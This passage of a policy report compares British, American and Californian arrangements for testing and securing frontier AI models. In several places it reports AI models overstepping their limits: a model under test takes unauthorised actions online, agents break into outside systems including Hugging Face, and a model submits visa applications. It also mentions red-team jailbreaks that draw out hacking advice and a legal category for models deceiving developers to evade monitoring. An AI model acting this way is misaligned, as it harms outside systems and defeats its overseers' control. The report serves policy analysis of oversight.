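The United Kingdom has roughly the opposite problem to the EU's. Its AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government, has far more technical staff than the EU's AI safety unit, but no legal power to demand a model, order a repair or delay a release. The institute does some of the testing, when developers let it, and studies how attackers could use AI. Developers keep the other security tasks. If expertise alone decided who does which task, Britain would have taken more of them away from developers than the EU has.

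### How Britain acquired the expertise

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million this year for the American equivalent. The British figure probably covers several years, but the gap is still large.

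The AI Security Institute hired quickly. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. The institute now says it has over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had roughly 100 employees in total.

Many of the institute's senior staff came from AI companies. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, had led the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Others came from intelligence. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in spring 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute can therefore bring together people who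 know how states attack and people who know how models work, which few developers can do.

Pay below the senior leadership goes up to £145,000 a year. That is generous for the British civil service, but many of the institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026.

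Wills wanted governments to offer recruits both public purpose and real authority. The AI Security Institute has recruited well while offering only public purpose. Its nearest substitute for authority is access to people who have it. Its August 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promises recruits "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

There is less public evidence on how long people stay. Some staff told The New York Times that they were doing a "tour of duty", which suggests a few years in government rather than a career. The leadership has changed often. By late November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of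 the AI Security Institute* (2026), and also took a post advising the government's AI Taskforce on security.

People also move from government to AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. ARIA is separate from the testing institute, but the institute's staff face the same temptation because they can multiply their pay by leaving.

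### Testing by invitation

The institute began testing models before release by early 2024. It has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. In March 2025 its director said that companies hand over unreleased models, though no law requires it, because they want to know about any dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

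The institute can therefore gain access to models that a less skilled body could not. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Around the same time, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. Such results help a government define the threat, but nobody in Britain has to build defences to match it.

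Companies still decide how much access the institute's testers get. Its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times. Its published work focuses on what models can do and how well their safeguards work, rather than on whether someone could steal the weights. It has, however, tested the internal monitors that some companies use to watch their AI agents.

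### What developers do with the findings

When testers get past a model's safeguards, they report it to the developer. In spring 2026 the institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Davies said that companies usually then try to fix the problem, report back, and work with the testers to strengthen the system.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let British and American government teams attack their safeguards in 2025 and then gave similar reports of how the work had strengthened those safeguards, as Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaboration as a way to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. Cavanaugh and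 Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

These accounts make it credible that testing leads companies to change their safeguards. But most come from people with a reason to present the arrangement as a success, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what share of the findings led to fixes, or which ones companies chose not to fix.

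The earlier illustration with invented numbers gives a rough idea of what goodwill can achieve. The right defence there cut the expected social loss from 50 to 25. Suppose the developer doesn't know the right defence, a voluntary tester identifies it with probability v, and the developer then adopts it with probability g. The expected loss is

50 − 25vg.

A regulator that orders one of two measures at random reduces the loss to 45. The voluntary tester does better when vg exceeds 0.2, so if its advice is always right, developers need to follow only slightly more than a fifth of it.

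How far that supports the British approach depends on the value of g. A developer that counts only its own losses would refuse this defence, because it costs 15 and saves the developer 8. It would accept repairs that cost less than 8, and might accept more expensive ones if bad publicity increased its own share of the damage. Goodwill should therefore work best for cheap repairs, such as a better filter on a chatbot's answers. It is least dependable when the developer should hold a model back for months while competitors release theirs.

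### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute and was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts a second missed submission by Anthropic within a month, after it released Claude Opus 5.5.

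The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access.

The institute was as competent in September as before, and it published new results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during the interruption. It could also have tested the new models after release, as any customer can, but its findings would have come too late to influence the decision to release them. The companies may have kept their goodwill toward the institute, but a third party with more influence over them objected, and Britain had no legal claim with which to counter the objection.

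### Best practice without mandates

The institute had by then changed its own practices. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after a model under test took unauthorised actions online, an incident it reported in August. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a rethink of how it designs tests and their surroundings. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, helped. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its evaluations.

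Eleven days later, the AI Security Institute set out what developers should do in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It says the most urgent need is for new technical practices and controls that close this gap, especially since risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. The three changes to the institute's own testing are controls of this type. The EU's Model Reports arrive too late to cover the development stage.

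But the statement creates no duty. The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort that could later inform formal standards. It presents this as part of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's commitment, made at the United Nations on 22 September, to work towards principles and standards that ensure the most capable systems are developed securely and with appropriate transparency. That commitment leaves open whether any of the standards will be binding on companies.

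Ministers have been no firmer about a bill. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but his letter gave no timetable (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this overstated the law. Copyright holders can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban, and copyright has no bearing on whether anyone guards a model's weights.

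The United Kingdom still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety in mid-November, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The next British initiative was another set of promises. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for responsible development. A charity drafted the principles after King Charles III had invited people to discuss the subject.

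### Should the testers become a regulator?

The campaign group ControlAI would turn the institute into a statutory regulator. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes one licence for training models above the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk, a second for large data centres, and a third for companies that build on licensed models. A board attached to the regulator could order a model to be shut down. To get a training licence, a developer would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, and the institute's staff are among the few officials anywhere who could judge those plans.

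The parliamentary committee makes a more limited case for legal powers. It values the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company assess a model's safety differently. The last point is the strongest, because a law is needed mainly when the developer and the tester disagree about a flaw, and the developer currently prevails in those cases. The committee lists the lack of powers to obtain models and to stop their deployment among ten gaps in the British system.

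Opponents reply that access and candour depend on the institute not being an enforcer. A company that wants help will show a tester its weakest points, but if the tester could fine it, it would probably involve its lawyers and supply little more than the statute required. The director's account of why developers share models supports this view, as does the red team's description of joint repairs. The institute may also find it easier to hire researchers as a laboratory than as an inspectorate, though this is conjecture.

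The September interruption weakens one half of this argument, because staying out of enforcement did not protect the institute's access once Washington objected. It is little evidence about candour, which could well suffer if the institute gained powers to punish developers. Legal powers might not have secured access in September either. The committee notes that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer facing contrary instructions from London and Washington might release the model in Britain later, or not at all.

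The government has a third option besides the present arrangement and ControlAI's. It could keep the institute as a technical authority with a legal right to test models, and give the power to punish to a separate regulator. It would be hard to decide what the testers may pass on. Companies would have the same reason to hold back as before if every flaw went to the regulator, but if none did, the regulator would have to build a second team of experts or act without knowing what the first one found. A workable rule might let testers keep flaws confidential while a developer repairs them, but require them to tell the regulator if the developer refuses. Even under this rule, developers would be somewhat more guarded in early conversations with the testers.

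### Why three years of expertise produced no duties

A shortage of expertise in government is a poor explanation for Britain's lack of an AI law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* lists developers' superior knowledge as one reason a bill is hard to write, along with disagreement about which risks come first and how to evaluate future systems. But Britain has done more than almost any other country to narrow that knowledge gap and still has not legislated. A lack of time is no better an explanation, since the government has had three years.

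A political explanation fits the evidence better. Narayan does not want a bill without a clear purpose, and Burnham plans to pursue a global code through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The developers' location also gives ministers a practical reason to prefer cooperation. Expertise may have contributed somewhat to this preference, because people who test models every week know how unsettled the right controls are. In its statement, the institute treats best practice as something it and the companies have yet to work out.

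Britain has built much of the public capacity that Schuett and colleagues called for, but has not enacted the principles meant to go with it. As a result, the institute can often tell whether a safeguard is good, but no law sets a standard that the safeguard must meet.

Several national safety institutes and independent evaluators use the institute's free testing software, Inspect, so its methods already shape how others test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard and the institute to help set requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. The institute's knowledge could then enter contracts and technical standards even though it has no power to punish developers.

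Yet the institute's expertise also depends on the companies. Its staff keep their skills current by working on models the public cannot yet use, and that work is probably part of why they accept lower pay. A 17-day interruption did little harm to this expertise. During a year-long interruption, staff would lose practice and some would probably leave, and the institute would then have less to offer the developers whose cooperation it needs.

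## The United States: classified testing and voluntary commitments

The United States could combine the EU's legal power over developers with Britain's technical expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so Congress can bind them directly, and the NSA knows from its own work how a state breaks into computers. But no federal law requires developers to let the government test frontier models, though California and New York have their own laws. Instead, the federal government runs classified tests on models that companies volunteer, and six companies have promised to regulate themselves.

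### A civilian centre with $10 million a year

The government's civilian testers work at a Commerce Department centre that has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill, as Fortune (2025) reported. She had reason to praise her staff, and the NSA could presumably match them in hacking, but the institute clearly had some expertise.

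In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. In March 2026 a presentation by NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus. Two concerned security, namely the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The others were adoption at home, adoption abroad and competition with China. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

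The centre's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to provide at least $84 million, which would roughly match the British budget. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Lobbying by developers is therefore not an obvious cause of the small budget, although one company's position is weak evidence of what other developers want.

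The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he lasted four days. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that the White House forced him out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, which is that it picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding.

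The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting director, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop. In November the centre still had no permanent head. Other people have left too, but there is no public count, so it is hard to tell how much expertise the centre has lost.

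In June 2026 the centre stopped publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an unsigned news tracker, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the halt and that there had been more than 40 evaluations before it.

Members of both parties objected when CAISI stopped publishing research on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick about the missing director and about the end of published findings on propaganda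 and censorship in Chinese models. Outside auditors and smaller companies can't compare their own results with a classified evaluation, as they could with a public one.

### Reporting to the White House

In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. By October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal and recent.

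Critics fear the arrangement will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or mute findings out of deference to the companies. Others argue working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who decide AI policy.

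A testing body doesn't lose its independence merely by being close to political leaders. Britain's institute is also close to the prime minister's office, but it publishes much of its work, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if it stops publishing about a particular model. The American centre had already stopped publishing when its officials began to report to the White House, so outsiders would now find it very hard to detect an altered finding.

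There is only a short record for judging the hope that the centre would gain influence. In the six months after Lutnick's invitation, the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing, and there was no sign of a larger budget. According to Reuters, it kept a role in the government's testing of models before release. That role gives the hope some support, since an ignored body would have no role at all, but the government has not explained how much weight it gives the centre's findings.

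### Executive Order 14409, step by step

According to Lawfare, the administration moved in spring 2026 from leaving AI companies mostly alone towards "dominating AI by understanding it". The main result was *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for testing frontier models. It does not name the civilian centre, and it mentions the Commerce Department only through NIST's director, one of the officials the lead agencies should consult.

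For a developer, the process runs as follows.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that description. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and others.
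3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to meet conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

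The government gets access to the model in the 30 days before its release to trusted partners, such as a power company. The partners can then look for flaws in their own systems before criminals get the same tool. Each step is optional for the developer. Under its final clause, the section cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The benchmark covers attacks that someone could carry out using a model, but not how well the developer guards the model's weights. A company could therefore pass every step of this process even if any competent intelligence service could steal its model.

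The Congressional Research Service points out that the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Federal systems that hold details of the models would also attract attackers, which is also a drawback of supervision. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear what staff and money the agencies have to build a benchmark. However, it is meant to add some expertise by directing the government's personnel office to expand its hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists.

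The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a framework came out of a White House meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government kept it private. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

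There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If it were published, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. These reasons apply much less to the review procedure. A company that was not at the meeting needs to know whom to contact and how long a review takes, and publishing this information would help an attacker very little.

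### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on its reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and has the final say on whether a given model meets it. No outside body with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would reach the public without review. A threshold that was too low would occupy its staff with harmless models, and the delays might lead developers to stop volunteering. Many regulators also write the standards they apply, but companies and courts can usually read and dispute those standards, whereas the NSA's is classified.

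The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services that outside assessors have examined.

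These laboratories would be independent of the developers, but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the department that funds them. They could probably still catch technical errors, which is the Federation's main concern, but they would be less able to resist if the NSA wanted a particular answer. A better-funded civilian centre could do the same checking without depending on the Defense Department, although CAISSI's new ties to the White House would raise a similar doubt about its independence.

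The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The order contains no such criteria, so a company that doesn't get early access cannot tell why. Publishing criteria seems the easier of the two reforms because it needs no access to classified tests.

### The White House Accord

The order covered only cyber capabilities. Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report that follows the text closely, each company promises four layers of controls and audits.

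The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
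| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The last of these is the least firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by then. Oddly, the companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against.

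The Accord resembles a management-based rule, except that no official reads the plan. Reports go to the company's board, and the text gives the government no right to see them. Recognising a sham plan is therefore left to an auditor whom the company pays, and who may be lenient as a result.

The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treats it as an achievement in its own right (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the agreement's text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

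### The task force and incident reports

The task force that agreed the dates, the Super Intelligence Force, is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It began work after a dispute about reporting. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification but did not name a penalty.

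Emil Michael, a defence official and a vice-chair of the task force, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, discussed no new laws or rules. The Associated Press reported that in November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor what the companies do under the Accord.

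### Which tasks the government keeps

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the executive order, also bears on model theft. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. This is the closest these documents come to the help from intelligence agencies that RAND thought SL5 would need, but the memorandum doesn't require companies to accept it.

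| Task | Government | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough in cyber operations to review; the order and the Accord name no attacker that a developer must withstand | Decides which attackers to prepare for |
| Choosing the defences | Can offer advice on data centres | Chooses its controls and sets its own minimum standards |
| Operating them | No role | Does all of it |
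| Testing them | Runs classified tests of models that developers volunteer | Checks its controls through an internal team and a hired auditor |
| Responding to attacks beyond the company's means | The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws; prosecutors pursue criminals who use AI; the task force plans a system for incident reports | Reports incidents and corrects the cause |

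The clearinghouse helps the victims of AI-assisted attacks more than it helps a developer under attack by a state. The Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in 2027.

### Did weakness lead to self-policing, or the reverse?

The centre is small and has no permanent director, so it could hardly supervise six of the world's richest companies. This weakness might seem to explain why the companies regulate themselves.

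The centre had skilled staff and agreements for early access to models before the administration decided how to use either. Most of its later troubles came from decisions made higher up, which a lack of skill at the centre would not explain. If the Washington Post's account is right, the White House removed a director with the relevant background because of his former employer. Officials stopped the centre from publishing work that it was able to produce. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that when the task force wanted a report on AI risk, it turned to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The budget is more ambiguous evidence, because Congress shares responsibility for it.

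The NSA is a better test case because it is an expert agency within the same government. If the government let developers police themselves because it lacked expertise, we would expect it to impose its strictest duties in cyber attack, the field it knows best. The NSA probably understands that field better than any developer does, and the order puts its director in charge of judging models, but developers may still refuse to submit them. The government seems to have chosen the NSA to do the testing because of its expertise, without making the testing compulsory.

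Expertise may also have influenced which threats the government took on. It chose to test models for cyber capabilities, where its specialists are strongest, and under the Accord it left biological and chemical threats to the companies. The federal government also employs biologists and chemists, yet the order set up no equivalent programme for them. Officials' alarm about hacking in spring 2026 could explain the choice equally well.

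Legal limits explain part of the voluntary approach. An executive order can't give an agency powers that the president doesn't have, and mandatory testing of every frontier model would probably need an act of Congress. However, the administration has put pressure on developers without a new statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic not widen access to Mythos, and the Congressional Research Service refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In September the White House also interrupted Britain's early access to American models. The administration has preferred to intervene case by case, which leaves companies unsure which model will be next.

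Some of the Accord's vagueness may be due to haste. The administration and the companies signed it during a run of alarming incidents and took two more months to agree on dates. The task force has time to add detail, since it has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. But haste does not explain why the commitments are voluntary, because the executive order had already ruled out licensing in June, before most of those incidents became public.

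The remaining explanation is politics, and the evidence for it is direct. The order's opening paragraph rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Trump presented self-policing as a success, not as a stopgap until the government had better staff. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that preventing overregulation was part of the task force's purpose. The government chose self-policing as its policy, and the centre's weakness is better explained as one result of that choice than as its cause.

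The centre's limited expertise could still affect how security duties are allocated later. Evaluators who cannot publish have less reason to stay, and leaving routine checks to company auditors could erode the skills the centre still has. A future Congress that wanted mandatory testing would then have to rebuild the centre first, or give the work to the NSA and accept that the public would see few of the results.

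## California and New York: developers write the safety plan and the state checks it

Congress has passed no law that makes frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, but a few states have, starting with California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *SB 53* in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so the state doesn't share Britain's difficulty in applying its laws to them.

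### What the developer must write

SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. One is securing "unreleased model weights", presumably any weights it hasn't published, against modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Others include deciding whether a model is dangerous, using outside assessors, and handling risks from models that its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

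SB 53 doesn't specify which attackers developers must defend against or which defences they must use. One company could prepare for foreign intelligence services and another only for ordinary criminals, and both would meet the requirement to describe their practices. According to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law is therefore a management-based rule, and a looser one than the EU's code, which sets a minimum strength of attacker that developers must prepare for.

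The framework binds the company that wrote it. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish a compliant one, makes a misleading statement about it or doesn't report an incident. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large". The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of annual revenue.

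This arrangement gives developers a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to keep its weights on isolated machines breaks the law if it moves them off those machines, while one that promises "appropriate controls" is much harder to catch in a violation. Customers and journalists may press for specifics by criticising an empty framework, but a company can redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as it describes the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Outsiders will therefore probably be least able to judge the security part of a framework.

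### Which incidents the state hears about

Developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
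- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

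A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a leading model's weights, and the developer would not have to report the theft to California under the first heading until someone got hurt. By then it might be impossible to connect the injury to the theft. This is a serious gap in a security law, because officials can most usefully warn other developers about the method in the weeks after a theft.

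Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

The state's other source of information is the companies' own employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

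Employees covered by the California AI law's whistleblower protections can supply expertise the state lacks because they know whether the published framework matches what the company does. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that someone had copied the weights would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

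### Who reads it all

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, but it doesn't require any agency to review their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's assessment that the law "does a little, not enough".

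Cal OES takes the reports through a portal on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's work on cyber incidents. This is a sensible place for them because staff who handle intrusions should be able to understand a report of one. Assessing a frontier model takes different skills, and there is no public count of how many Cal OES staff have them. SB 53 itself appropriated no money for the work.

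The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, formerly at Oxford. Chen co-wrote the most detailed study of how California should carry out the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

According to the Carnegie report, governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices because they "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", and lets public bodies check the companies' claims. The state's earlier *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called this approach "trust but verify".

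So far the law provides more for trusting developers than for verifying what they do. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident reports. Officials can't set the level of detail or sort the reports well without a fairly good idea of what developers should be doing.

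### The first year

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first prominent test of California's SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, which didn't trigger the law either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable in Europe.

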